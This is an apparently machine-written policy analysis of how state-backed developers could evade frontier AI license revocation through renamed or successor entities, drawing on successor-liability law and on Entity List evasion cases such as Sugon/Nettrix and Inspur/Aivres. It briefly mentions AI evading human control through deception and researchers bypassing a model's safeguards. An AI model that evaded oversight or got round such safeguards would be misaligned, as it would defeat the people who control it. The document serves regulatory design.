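# Successor Entities and Renaming as a Way Around AI License Revocation

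## What it means to revoke a frontier AI license

A frontier AI license would be a permission, granted under common rules, to develop or deploy the most capable AI models. Revocation withdraws that permission. Researchers and legislators have discussed such licenses since at least 2023, mostly as a requirement a government would place on companies within its borders. An international version would face a further difficulty, because a government might want a revoked developer's work to continue. If the revocation binds only the original organization, that government can close it and open another under a new name, with the same staff, computers and models.

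*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models (general models adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Examples of such capabilities include enabling a non-expert to design a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. The definition deliberately includes models not yet shown to be dangerous, because training can produce dangerous capabilities the developer didn't expect.

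A frontier developer is an organization that makes frontier AI models. Few exist. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten in the United States and estimate that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the American group. Chinese companies developing frontier models include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

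### What the license would cover

Anderljung and colleagues describe two kinds of license. A deployment license would let a developer release a model widely once it had shown that the model met a set of safety standards, much as a drug company may sell a medicine after testing. A development license would come before training and might depend on security against theft and a prior risk assessment. They see a case for a development license because a model can do harm before release if it is stolen or used internally, and some developers may never intend to release their models. Licensing at the development stage is less common in other industries, but the United States does require a special certificate for experimental aircraft and registration for most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins.

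The choice between revoking a deployment license and revoking a development license matters a good deal for a state-backed developer, meaning one that a government owns, funds, directs or protects. The government may be such a developer's only important customer, and the developer may not need a public release. Losing a deployment license would then affect it little, and only the loss of a development license would require it to stop training.

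*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the process further, into computing hardware, training and deployment, which could each require a license. In Smith's example, Microsoft holds a license for its data centers, while OpenAI needs one license to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A regulator could then revoke OpenAI's training license and leave Microsoft's in force, and Microsoft could lawfully offer the same machines to the next applicant.

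Revoking a frontier AI license ends the developer's permission to do the licensed work, and the organization can resume only with a new license. Regulators also have milder penalties. A fine leaves the permission in force, so a developer backed by a national treasury can pay and carry on. A suspension stops the work for a time, or until the developer meets some condition. Because the license still exists, its holder has a reason to stay intact and regain its use. Anderljung and colleagues discuss revocation as a tool for particularly egregious cases and point to finance, where European supervisors can withdraw a bank's authorization. On its own, revocation does not disband a developer's staff, shut down its data centers, or erase its model weights, the numbers set by training that make up a model and that anyone with access can copy.

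Suppose several countries have agreed on common rules and each has licensed developers. The regime then validly revokes the license of a state-backed developer. If a formally separate organization later carries on the same work with a substantial part of the old developer's people, equipment, models or direction, it is a successor. Whether the revocation applies to it depends on whether the license was attached to the firm, its facilities, its people or the state.

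### Where things stood in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no international regime grants or revokes frontier AI licenses. The closest diplomatic step came on September 22, when the Dutch government published a statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries together with the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories want mandatory testing before release. They also ask UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. These powers are weaker than granting and revoking licenses, yet the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign.

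The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that the American government sees no need for global controls, while China is not opposed to oversight within the UN. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency.

Governments have also collected safety pledges from AI developers, but a company that breaks one has no license to revoke. Six developers signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls in September, which *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes as self-regulatory. On December 6, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported a December 31 deadline for hiring the auditors, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. *UK secures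 latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) covers ten principles that came out of a meeting in Scotland and that several companies have accepted.

### Regulating the firm or the model

Anderljung and colleagues note in a footnote that a regulator could license either the activity or the entity. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for making the entity the main target. They object that model-based rules usually apply only above some amount of training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. In September of that year, OpenAI released o1, which improved by "thinking" longer before it answered. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below that threshold. Some dangers also have little to do with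 any particular model, such as a firm's failure to guard an algorithmic secret or vet new employees.

So they would apply the rules to companies. Their sample wording covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They take no position on what the rules should require. The requirements could range from disclosure to site licenses and continuous inspections like those in the nuclear power industry.

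One objection is that a company could split itself into several, none of which spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that existing law already has ways to deal with this. Courts can "pierce the veil" and hold owners liable for a company's acts, bankruptcy judges can pool the assets of related companies, and labor and banking law have their own tests for firms that operate as one or share a controller. They add that a bad-faith split would be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier.

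These legal tools are a good answer for a private company in a country whose government wants the rule to work. They are much weaker against a state-backed developer, because they belong to national law, and the government whose courts would have to use them arranged the new company. After a company splits, the related companies exist side by side and an auditor can add up their accounts, but a successor may open after the first company has closed, with no shareholding between the two.

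### The American order of June 12, 2026

The closest thing to a revocation so far was an order covering two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days after the release, Anthropic received the order in a letter that a US official confirmed came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that access to its other models continued.

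Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same software flaws, but the company still trained a new filter against the technique. It also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned on July 1.

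The government's order to Anthropic was not a revocation, because Anthropic held no developer's license to revoke. An executive order of June 2 had expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. The government has not published its letter to Anthropic, so the legal basis has to be inferred. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it was most likely an "is informed" letter under the export control regulations, which let the Commerce Department tell a company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* points to the same power and calls the breadth of its use unprecedented. If they are right, the order imposed a new license requirement rather than withdrawing an existing license.

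Export control law also has no license to be an AI developer. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum from the Biden years, describes the law's two main lists. One contains more than 3,000 items that exporters may not send abroad, or to certain countries, without a license. The other, the Entity List, contains people and companies to whom exports require a license. A company on the Entity List loses supplies but may still do research. In Anthropic's case, the government in effect suspended two products, and the company got both models back in under three weeks by meeting conditions. It kept its staff, its other models and its freedom to train the next one.

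Some observers still see a licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an advocacy piece from the Center for American Progress, a think tank hostile to the administration, notes that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks after the Anthropic order, and launched it broadly only after officials agreed. Even on this reading, officials decide about one model at a time. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that the administration had still not published its framework for such releases in mid-October. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act and other bills but has not yet settled the matter by statute.

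Renaming can also undermine a control on named models. Developers build new models by adjusting and combining old ones, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that any rule can neatly define when the result counts as new. A regulator that restricts a model would therefore have to judge whether a later model is the same one, just as a regulator that restricts a firm would have to judge whether a later firm is the same developer.

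### Why a state might rebuild, and why it might not

Military need is probably the strongest motive. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. That finding concerns whole technologies, but a revocation removes only one developer. The state still has a substitute of sorts unless it has no other licensed frontier developer at home.

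The data centers and model weights already paid for are another reason to continue, though the past spending itself is not. They survive the revocation, and a new organization that takes them over may need little more than a budget and a director. Prestige is a further reason, since a government that has presented a company as a national achievement will dislike seeing foreigners close it.

A government may also distrust the regime even when the decision against it was sound. The June order shows how easily this can happen. The reasons were secret, the order did not cover other companies' models, and Just Security reports speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out. That dispute was between a government and a company in its own country, and suspicion would surely be greater if officials from rival states helped make the decision.

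But if a state rebuilds a developer that has lost its license, other members might restrict trade with that state, withdraw recognition from its remaining developers or cut off its supply of advanced chips. The last threat is credible because the United States already restricts exports of such chips to China and in December 2022 put a number of AI chip companies with ties to the Chinese military sector on the Entity List. The threat is weaker against a country that has lived under those controls for years, because it has less left to lose. Losing standing matters most to a government that wants a say in the rules. A developer with a realistic way back to a license, as Anthropic had a way back to its two models, gives its government less reason to rebuild it elsewhere.

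### Three routes and two measures of time

A state that decides to rebuild has three main routes. It can register a new company, which either applies for a license as a newcomer or works without one. It can place the work in a subsidiary, perhaps under a state-owned group with a respectable record, though an investigator can then trace the ownership. Or it can move the work into a military institute, where secrecy law covers the staff and budget and a regime limited to civilian AI would have no authority.

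Two intervals measure how much a revocation achieves against successor entities and renaming. Rebuild time runs from the revocation until a successor is doing the forbidden work. Detection lag runs from then until regulators apply the restriction to the successor. The lag includes delays after detection, so if inspectors recognize the successor on its first day and lawyers then argue for a year, the lag is a year.

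If a state answers every new restriction with another successor, taking a fixed time R to rebuild, and the regime takes a fixed time L to detect and respond to each one, the forbidden work goes on for a share L / (R + L) of the time. To use invented figures, if rebuilding takes three months and the response takes nine, the work continues three quarters of the time. If rebuilding takes a year and the response three months, the share falls to a fifth. The formula somewhat overstates the regime's effect, because a successor that inherits the weights starts where the last one stopped. A state that prepares the successor before the revocation can also bring R close to zero.

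Both intervals depend on what the license covers. If it covers deployment, the forbidden work begins with a release, which customers can see, but if it covers development, the forbidden work begins with training, which can stay hidden inside a data center. OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 appeared, so a detection lag of that length could give a successor entity time to produce a new generation of models.

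## When a new organization counts as the same developer

Part of the detection lag is legal, because regulators who have found a new laboratory must still show that it is a continuation of the developer whose license was revoked. The state backing the laboratory will deny this. The closest existing rules come from corporate, labor and competition law, where courts have long had to decide whether a new firm takes on an old firm's legal responsibilities.

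### What a developer is made of

Diamantis, a law professor who studies corporate identity, observes that companies have no boundary that science could discover. Nothing visible distinguishes an Apple employee from a Microsoft employee, for example. Any list of a developer's parts is therefore partly a choice. Six parts matter for a license, and they differ considerably in how easily they can move to a new organization and how much of the move an outsider can see.

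Legal personality is the capacity to own property, go to court and hold a license in one's own name. A government ends one legal person and creates another rather than transferring legal personality between them. On a single day in February 1961, according to the U.S. Supreme Court, Cuba dissolved its foreign trade bank and set up ministry trading houses to take over part of the bank's capital. Such acts are usually recorded in a company register or a published decree.

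Ownership changes about as easily, with an entry in a share register. Control is harder to see because it can come from a loan, a rent-free building or a phone call from a minister.

Staff and leaders carry unwritten know-how, but they have to agree to move, or the state has to make them. Former colleagues would notice if a few hundred researchers changed employer at once, though a state can hide what they do next or leave them on the old payroll while they work for the new laboratory.

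Computing equipment is the hardest part of a developer to move, but it can change owners while staying in place. A data center and its power supply are hard to conceal. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that regulators can track which companies are scaling up pretraining, the long first stage of training, by following computing power and energy use. This method worked best while larger pretraining runs were the main source of progress. An observer can also see that a data center is busy without knowing whose model is running there.

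A developer transfers model weights, code and training data by copying them, so nothing goes missing from the original location. Even an inspector who watches a developer delete its weights cannot confirm that no other copy exists.

The last component is the funder and its purpose. A state-backed developer keeps the same funder through every reorganization, though the budget may be secret and outsiders may have to infer the purpose from what the laboratory builds and for whom. A government can easily replace the legal entity and the registered owner, so their replacement is poor evidence that the work has stopped.

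### The forms a change can take

Company lawyers and sanctions officials have names for the usual reorganizations. They differ in which components change.

| Change | Legal person | Owner or controller | People, machines and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Same, under a new name | Same | Stay |
| Alias | Same, with a second name in use | Same | Stay |
| Front company | New | Hidden | May move, or the front may only buy supplies |
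| Subsidiary | New | The old developer | Some or all move |
| Sister company | New | The old developer's owner | Some or all move |
| Spin-off | New | Usually the old shareholders at first | One division moves whole |
| Asset sale | The buyer | The buyer's owners | Whatever the contract lists, plus any staff the buyer hires |
| Absorption into a ministry | None of its own | The state | Most or all move |

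A renaming or an alias creates no new organization, so a revocation should still apply after either one if it identifies the developer by registration number and address as well as by name. A front is a company that conceals its link to the developer, so a subsidiary or sister company can also be a front. An investigator can trace a sister company through the common owner, but if that owner is a state, every other state enterprise in the country has the same link. Asset sales need the most care because honest buyers also use them.

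A name alone can identify the wrong company. In *State of New York v. National Service Industries, Inc.* (2006), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit described what happened to Serv-All, a uniform rental company on Long Island. In 1988 it sold almost everything it had, including the right to its name. The buyer kept trading as Serv-All, while the original company renamed itself C-L Dissolution Corporation and dissolved a few months later. A list that held only the name would have pointed to the buyer and missed the original company.

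### Corporate law: who kept a stake

Under American law, a company that buys another's assets does not ordinarily take on the seller's debts. This rule protects buyers who act in good faith. The Illinois State Bar Association's account of a 2020 ruling notes that it also keeps struggling businesses saleable, which saves jobs. To protect creditors, courts make four exceptions. The buyer is liable for the debts if it agreed to take them on, if the sale amounted to a merger, if the buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller, or if the sale was meant to escape the debts.

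The Illinois Supreme Court applied the "mere continuation" test narrowly in *Vernon v. Schuster* (1997). Two building owners in Chicago had bought a boiler from Diversey Heating and Plumbing, a one-man business that guaranteed parts of it for ten years. The proprietor died in 1993, and his son carried on the same trade under the same name. When the boiler failed the next winter, the son refused to honor the guarantee and the owners paid $8,203 for a new one. Like most American courts, the court asked whether the legal entity had continued, which depends chiefly on whether the same people own and run it. It ruled for the son because the owner had changed, even though the business had continued. Three justices dissented and would have weighed all the circumstances.

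The de facto merger test failed in much the same way against Serv-All's buyer. Serv-All had sent drums of dry-cleaning solvent to a landfill, and New York State spent more than $12 million, counting interest, on the cleanup. It sued the company that had since absorbed the buyer. Courts look for four signs of a merger in disguise:

- the old owners keep a stake
- the old company soon winds up
- the buyer takes on the obligations needed to keep the business running
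- management, staff, premises and operations carry over

The defendant did not dispute the last three. The buyer had kept the trucks, the customers and all but one of the drivers. But it had paid about $2.2 million in cash, so Serv-All's owners kept no interest in the business, and the state lost. If the buyer had paid in its own shares, their stake would normally have counted as continuing.

The Second Circuit once used a broader test in pollution cases because it thought the ordinary tests were too easy to evade. It abandoned the broader test after concluding from a 1998 Supreme Court decision that judges could not make special successor rules for the pollution statute. Drafters of an AI treaty who want a broader test would be wise to put it in the text. Leaving the test to local law would also produce different results even within one country. Business Law Today's *The Muddy Bog That Is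 Successor Liability* reports that Texas has eliminated both mere continuation and de facto merger, while a recent New Jersey decision suggests that mere continuation there does not require the same owners.

Asking who owns the new organization makes sense in a dispute over a debt, because if the buyer paid a fair price, creditors can pursue the money the old company received for its assets. But a revocation is meant to stop an activity, and a buyer can continue that activity whatever it paid for the machines and weights. Where the state owned the old developer and owns the new one, the ownership test is too broad, because every state laboratory has the same shareholder, including those whose licenses are in good order.

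### Labor law: who does the work

Labor law has two tests for whether a new company takes on an old company's obligations. If the new company is the "alter ego" of the old one, it is bound by the old company's obligations as if the two were one employer. If it shows "substantial continuity" with the old company, it is a new employer, but it must bargain with the union that represented the old company's workers if most of its employees came from there.

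The D.C. Circuit's *Island Architectural Woodwork, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2018) is a good guide to the alter ego test, and its facts resemble what regulators might find at a successor laboratory. Island, a unionized maker of office interiors, helped set up a non-union company called Verde to build one of its products, a movable partition. Verde opened in October 2013 in Island's back building, with Island's equipment and several of its people. Two daughters of Island's chief executive ran Verde and together owned 64 percent of it. Verde paid no rent for eight months, which saved it about $140,000. The two companies put most of their dealings in writing only in October 2014, the day before they answered a subpoena from the Board, the federal agency that handles labor disputes, and they gave two of the agreements an effective date a year earlier.

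The administrative judge who first heard the case ruled for Island and Verde, largely because they had no owner in common. The Board reversed him, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the Board. The factors for deciding whether two companies count as the same are management, business purpose, operations, equipment, customers, supervision and ownership. No single factor is decisive, and a motive to evade the law carries substantial weight. Then-Judge Brett Kavanaugh dissented, and the majority noted that he stressed the lack of common ownership.

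The leading case on substantial continuity is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fall River Dyeing & Finishing Corp. v. NLRB* (1987). Sterlingwale, a textile dyeing firm in Massachusetts, laid off its production workers in February 1982 and closed that summer. One of its former officers and the president of a major customer formed a new company, acquired the plant and machines, and started work in September. Of the twelve supervisors they hired, eight had been supervisors at Sterlingwale and three had been production workers there. By mid-January 1983 the new company had its first full shift of 55 workers, 36 of them from Sterlingwale. The Court held that the new company was a successor and had to bargain with the Sterlingwale workers' union. The seven-month gap between the two companies did not matter when so much else was the same, and neither did the new company's recruiting through newspaper advertisements.

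The date of the count did matter. By mid-April the company had grown to 107 workers, and the 52 or 53 from Sterlingwale were just short of half. The Board counted in January, when the company had what the Board calls a "substantial and representative complement" of workers. In a footnote the Court explained that the Board looks at whether the old company's workers make up a majority of the new company's workforce, not whether most of them moved there.

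Labor law binds more successor companies than corporate law does because its purposes are different. Skadden (2013), a law firm, lists the reasons the U.S. Supreme Court gave in an earlier case, *Golden State Bottling*: avoiding labor strife, making sure workers aren't deterred from using their rights, and protecting employees whom the old firm had wronged. The question in *Fall River* was therefore how the change looked to the workers who stayed. If they were doing the same jobs on the same machines, they would expect the same union. This test is a poor guide to who can build a frontier model, because a cook and the head of training each count as one employee. The Court also acknowledged that the outcome rests largely with the new employer, which decides whom to hire. The procedure is slow as well. The union filed its charge in November 1982, and the final ruling came in June 1987.

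### When the owner is a state

In 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court held that Cuba could not escape its obligations under international law by moving assets from one legal entity to another. Cuba's foreign trade bank, Bancec, had sued the American bank now called Citibank for $193,280.30 owed on a shipment of sugar. Cuba had seized Citibank's branches in the meantime, and Citibank wanted to subtract their value from what it owed. By then Cuba had dissolved Bancec, and the claim later passed to a ministry, then to one state trading company and then another. Courts normally presume that a state company is separate from its state, but the Court allowed the subtraction. It declined to set a "mechanical formula" for later cases.

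This ruling is the closest to the problem of a revoked developer, and it required neither common staff nor proof of a motive to evade. Its reasoning applies more widely than it could be enforced, because in this case Citibank was holding the money and Cuba had come to an American court to get it. A licensing regime would have similar leverage over a successor that applied for a license or needed imported chips, but very little over one that wanted nothing from abroad.

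The European case concerned a cigarette cartel that ran in Italy from 1993 to 2001. A state tobacco administration took part until 1999, when a new public company took over its manufacturing and sales, though the administration continued to exist. The European Court of Justice's *Responsibility for breach of the competition rules can be passed on* (2007), a press release on the judgment, explains that the new company could bear the whole penalty if the same public authority controlled both bodies. The court also considered it relevant whether both had carried out essentially the same commercial instructions, a question it left to the Italian courts. This test of economic continuity suits state-backed developers better than the American corporate tests because it combines control with a continuing activity. However, it was designed to keep competition fines enforceable, and applying it requires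 evidence of what the public authority ordered, which is easier to establish for cigarette prices than for military research.

### Four hard cases

Suppose the revoked developer was a private company that depended on contracts from a ministry and has since closed. In three of the four cases below, the ministry owns the new organization. In the other, an unconnected company buys the data centers for cash. The verdicts are inferences from the decisions above. The last row shows whether the new organization would be a successor for licensing purposes, meaning that it carries on the work with a substantial part of the old developer.

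| Test | All staff move, weights destroyed | Weights move, no staff | Honest buyer takes the data centers | State program hires a third of the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mere continuation | No | No | No | No |
| De facto merger | No | No | No | No |
| Alter ego | Probably | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| Substantial continuity | Probably | No | Only if most of its workers are the old technicians | Only if they are most of the new staff |
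| Economic continuity | If the ministry controlled the old company | If the ministry controlled the old company | No | If the ministry controlled the old company and the program continues its work |
| Successor to a license | Yes, once frontier work resumes | Yes, once frontier work resumes | No | Depends on who they are and what they do |

When all the staff move, both labor tests probably apply even if the new laboratory starts with new machines. In an earlier Supreme Court case, a security company called Burns took over a contract to guard airport property and had a duty to bargain because 27 of its 42 guards came from the previous contractor. Destroying the weights lengthens the rebuild time because the new laboratory must train again, but its researchers remember what worked, and the developer is still recognizably the same.

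The borrowed tests work worst when only the weights are transferred. An institute with its own competent engineers could copy the weights and continue the old developer's training. If the two shared no staff or owners, the institute would probably not count as a successor under any American test. The closest precedent is California's "product line" rule, under which a company that buys a product line and keeps making the product can be liable for defects in units the seller made. New York's highest court rejected this rule in 2006, as the Second Circuit recounts. The New York court feared that the rule would ruin small businesses and thought it wrong to blame a company for goods that another had put on the market. Neither objection applies strongly to a state institute that is itself doing the forbidden training.

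A cloud company that buys the data centers and keeps the technicians could have to bargain with their union under Fall River. That would do the company little harm, but treating it as a revoked developer would be a serious mistake and would discourage anyone from buying a closed developer's machines for ordinary use. The company does not continue the developer's work, so it is not a successor. That would change if the ministry rented the machines back for its own frontier training.

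Suppose the state program hires a third of the old developer's 600 researchers. The labor test requires a majority of the new organization's staff to come from the old one, so the result depends on the program's size. If the program employs 300 people, the 200 researchers are two thirds of its staff and it meets the test. If it employs 1,000, they are a fifth and it does not, although the same people bring the same knowledge. A ministry could get that result by putting the program inside a large institute. A license rule should therefore also consider what share of the old developer's senior technical staff has moved to the new organization, and whether they are doing their old jobs.

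### Yes or no, and whether intent matters

Criminal law shows the trouble with an all-or-nothing rule. In *Successor Identity*, Diamantis writes that a corporation that emerges from a merger or spin-off is liable for all the crimes of every corporation that went into it. He objects that this discourages useful reorganizations and can punish the wrong company. He would hold a successor liable only if it inherits its predecessor's "compliance vulnerabilities", the weaknesses that let the crime happen. He expects this to give companies a strong reason to reform themselves while they reorganize.

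Applied to AI, his proposal would make the relevant components depend on why the developer lost its license. If its managers lied to inspectors, a new laboratory under the same managers inherits the fault, whatever models it uses. If the model was dangerous, whoever holds its weights inherits the fault. The weakness is that a state can stage a reform, with a new director and a new safety office, and then argue for months about whether the fault is gone. The new organization should have to prove that it is, and should not do frontier work until it does.

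A regulator should weigh how closely a new organization resembles the old developer, then decide yes or no whether the revocation covers it, because at any given moment an organization either may train a frontier model or may not. It should apply milder measures to cases that fall short. Labor law already works roughly like this, since an alter ego takes on all the old employer's obligations and a mere successor only has to bargain with the union. A program that had hired a third of the revoked developer's researchers might likewise keep its license on condition that it accepts inspections and reports whom it hires. Even if evasion is as obvious as Ball and Ramakrishnan expect, a regulator would still have to find that the new organization counts as the same developer, and a known standard would shorten the dispute.

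Treating a new organization as the same developer should not require proof that it was created to evade the revocation. The Board could show a motive in Island's case because it had a subpoena, the late paperwork, and an e-mail in which the chief executive complained of the "plight" of union contractors. An international inspector would seldom get the equivalent from a defense ministry. An innocent motive also would not make the work safer. A government may sincerely believe that it is founding a new national laboratory, but if it has given that laboratory the old weights and the old research leaders, the work that the revocation was meant to stop has resumed. The new company in Fall River was a successor, and nobody had to show that it meant to evade anything. The NLRB has defended a finding against a medical center even under the alter ego test, which usually targets shams, regardless of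 whether the center's founders meant to evade labor law.

The definition of a successor already excludes anyone who does not carry on the work, so honest buyers do not need an intent requirement to protect them. Evidence of a plan to evade, such as backdated contracts or false statements about who owns a building, should still count toward finding that the new organization is the same developer, just as such evidence counts before the Board. It is also a good reason for a heavier penalty.

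## Sanctioned companies that continued under other names

An international AI regulator would face problems closer to those of sanctions officials than those of courts. Courts learn about a successor when someone sues it, but sanctions officials have to find successors themselves, often in countries where they cannot issue a subpoena. The American Entity List is particularly useful because several Chinese companies on it make servers for training and running AI models.

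A listing restricts a company's purchases rather than its work. Rebuild time in these cases is therefore the time from a listing until a related organization outside the list can buy American technology. Detection lag is the time from then until the government restricts that organization too.

### A university with two names

China's National University of Defense Technology used another name without creating a new organization. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in February 2015 for using American processors in supercomputers that officials believed were simulating nuclear explosions. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which keeps the list, reported in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) that the university then bought goods as Hunan Guofang Keji University, using four addresses that were not on the list. The alias was close to the university's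 own name left untranslated, since "guofang keji" is Chinese for national defense science and technology and the university is in Hunan province. Three of the four addresses were on one street in Changsha, the city already given in the university's entry.

The Bureau added the alias and the addresses in June 2019. Until then, an exporter who looked only for exact matches of names and addresses would have missed the university, although someone who read Chinese could have guessed the connection.

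### Sugon, Nettrix and Changkuai

In the same rule, the Bureau listed Sugon, a maker of servers and supercomputers. Sugon was one of three organizations leading China's work on exascale computers, which perform a billion billion calculations per second, and it had publicly acknowledged military customers. Its entry included nine aliases. The Bureau also listed Hygon (spelled "Higon" on the list), a chip designer majority-owned by Sugon, and two companies in which Hygon had a stake. So American officials looked for other names and subsidiaries at the start, but they could not list a company that did not exist yet.

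Qin Xiaoning founded Nettrix that December. She had just been a Sugon vice president and head of its systems products division, and about 200 former Sugon employees joined her. In August 2024 Asia Times concluded from public information that they had set up Nettrix to keep their access to American processors. By December 2022 Nettrix had partnerships with more than a hundred suppliers, including Intel and Nvidia. In 2023 it became China's third-largest supplier of servers built around GPUs, the chips used for most AI training.

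Nettrix came to wide attention through a New York Times investigation by Swanson and Fu (2024), *With Smugglers and Front Companies, China Is Skirting American A.I. Bans*. According to Asia Times, the investigation found that all of Nettrix's top executives had come from Sugon, that Nettrix shared a complex with Sugon near Suzhou, and that the two companies sold servers to several of the same organizations. Nettrix therefore had much of Sugon's leadership and trade as a new legal entity. It had never disclosed its shareholders. Sugon told investors in February 2024 that it did business with Nettrix but had no shareholding relationship with it.

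Nettrix denied helping Sugon get around the sanctions and said its sales broke no rules. It also denied belonging to any network connected to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state body behind several companies on the site. Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft all worked with Nettrix and said they complied with the law, The Decoder reports. Sugon said it had laid off hundreds of employees after the listing, which suggests an innocent explanation, that some of them started another server company. That could account for most of the 200 employees, but it accounts less well for the departure of a serving vice president, or for a 2021 Sugon brochure that mentioned Nettrix in connection with a new Intel-powered server.

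Qin's investment alongside former colleagues does not show that they give her orders. She was a partner with Sugon's president and another senior Sugon executive in an investment vehicle that owned 12.86 percent of Hygon, and Asia Times describes the two men as still being her bosses. But her share of the vehicle was only 1.11 percent, and the investment could be left over from her years at Sugon.

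Asia Times also describes a division of labor in which Sugon brought in state customers, a company called Suma made the servers, and Nettrix obtained foreign chips. Sugon had sold its 30 percent stake in Suma in July 2019, a month after the listing, to a firm legally represented by a Sugon executive. If the companies did divide the work this way, a regulator who compared Sugon with any one of them would have found only part of the old business. An AI developer could divide itself similarly, with its researchers in one organization, its data centers in another and its model weights in a third. A regulator should therefore be able to assess related organizations together.

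The United States added Nettrix and two companies with Suma in their names to its Entity List on March 25, 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) gives two grounds: the companies had helped develop exascale supercomputers and had provided significant manufacturing capabilities to Sugon. The bureau did not find that Nettrix was Sugon under another name, and the listing did not require that finding. A committee of government departments can add a company by majority vote, without prior notice or public comment, if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company threatens American interests.

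A shortage of staff and money is thus a more likely cause of the long delay over Nettrix than the law. Nobody had to prove that Nettrix was the same company as a sanctioned one, and its executives' careers were public record. Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, called the work "an enormously difficult job" and said limited resources held it back. The Bureau's annual budget was $191 million.

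In July 2026 The Wire China connected another company, Changkuai, to both Sugon and Nettrix. Changkuai markets servers and was at that time one of the Chinese partners named on Nvidia's website. It dates its own founding to 2023. The reporters found three links:

- Changkuai's website carries a government registration number that belongs to Hygon.
- Its ten patent applications since August 2025 all name the same three inventors, and those names also appear on patents filed by Sugon and by Nettrix.
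- It advertises its servers in almost the same words as Nettrix.

None of the four companies answered the reporters' questions. The registration number is probably the best clue because it comes from an official record, but Hygon might have set up the website for a business partner. The three matching names on the same patents could belong to different people, but that would be quite a coincidence. The advertising is weak evidence, since resellers often copy a manufacturer's text. Together, the clues make some connection likely, but they don't show who controls Changkuai or whether it buys anything for Sugon. Nvidia told The Wire China that companies in its partner network do not necessarily receive its products.

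If Changkuai did start in 2023, it existed before Nettrix lost access to American technology, so it could be a replacement that someone prepared in advance or a sister company with its own business.

### Inspur and Aivres

Inspur is one of the world's largest server makers and was once among Nvidia's most important partners. The United States listed Inspur Group on March 2, 2023, accusing it of supporting China's military modernization. The listing did not cover its California distribution unit, then called Inspur Systems. By August, Inspur's main listed company was calling the unit Aivres Systems in an interim report, according to a September 2026 Asia Times account. IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip* (2026), which summarizes another New York Times investigation, reports that Aivres kept the same offices and workforce.

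Inspur did not have to rebuild the unit, which had never been under the restriction. The unit continued under a name that customers and officials would be less likely to recognize.

Published accounts of Aivres's ownership later changed. The August 2023 report still described Aivres as wholly owned, but the next annual report, in April 2024, did not mention it. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Inspur held about a third, but summaries of that report differ. Asia Times puts the stake at 33 percent of Aivres, while PC Gamer describes it as a third of Aivres's parent company. Tom's Hardware says only that "some claim" Inspur is a part-owner. Some Chinese commentators have named a state-owned enterprise, China Greatwall Technology Group, as the new owner, without citing an official announcement. A one-third stake would be too small for Inspur's listing to extend to Aivres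 under the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which covers companies at least half owned by a listed company.

According to the New York Times investigation, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of this was servers with Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. The reporters used thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts, and visited sites in three regions. The exports went to Southeast Asia. Asia Times reports that Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, ultimately used the servers, while IANS reports that the goods then went to China. These are different claims, because a Chinese company can rent a server in Malaysia or Indonesia over the internet without importing it.

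The Wall Street Journal traced one transaction in which Aivres sold an Indonesian company 32 server racks holding about 2,300 Blackwell chips. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup developing AI for finance and health, then gained access to the chips in Jakarta. Lawyers consider the arrangement completely legal, according to Tom's Hardware.

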